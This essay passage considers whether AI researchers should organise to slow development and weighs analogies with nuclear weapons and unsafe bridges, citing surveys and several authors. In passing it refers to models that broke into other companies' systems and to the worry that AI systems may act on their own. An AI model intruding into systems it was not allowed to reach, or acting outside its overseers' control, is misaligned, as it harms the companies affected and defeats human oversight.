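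So even among people who took the danger seriously, many did not want to slow down. Most of those surveyed did not work at frontier laboratories, only a minority of those invited replied, and the survey predates the models that broke into other companies' systems. Opinion inside the laboratories may have shifted a good deal since then. But a guild open to everyone in the field might vote for faster progress, as the American Chemical Society once voted against a treaty on poison gas. A guild limited to people who already favour restraint would be more united but much smaller.

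### Is AI like the bomb?

People who want restraint often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that AI improving AI could become "like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Some experts hope for a treaty like those on nuclear arms, with inspections on both sides.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which changed civilian life as well as armies, rather than to a weapon. An engineer who stops work on a general AI model therefore also stops work on medical research and on tools that more than a billion people use, whereas a physicist who refused to work on bombs withheld nothing that the public used. Other people can therefore accuse the engineer of doing harm by refusing.

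In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands will fail, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. They add that such attempts could concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Their argument is convincing for existing models but weaker for the next frontier model, which only a few companies can train and which needs many specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide.

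Once the physicists knew how many neutrons each fission released, they could estimate whether a chain reaction was possible, and people who disagreed about politics could accept the number. AI researchers have no comparable number for the danger of the next model. Hubinger's 10 per cent is an informed judgement, and a colleague with the same information might put it at 1 per cent or 50. This makes it harder for them to agree on when to stop than it was for seismologists to agree on what counted as a nuclear test.

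The analogy between AI engineers and nuclear physicists works better for the people than for the technology. Both groups feared a rival, depended on a government that wanted the product, and found that their warnings drew more attention than their refusals. AI engineers also worry that their systems may act on their own, a worry no physicist had about a bomb in storage.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the AI risk research group, prefers to compare AI with a bridge. In response to the July statement, he wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone on it, "it'd be closed immediately". City officials can close a bridge, and engineers who approve an unsafe one can lose their licences. The engineers who signed the July statement asked the government to help create something similar for AI.
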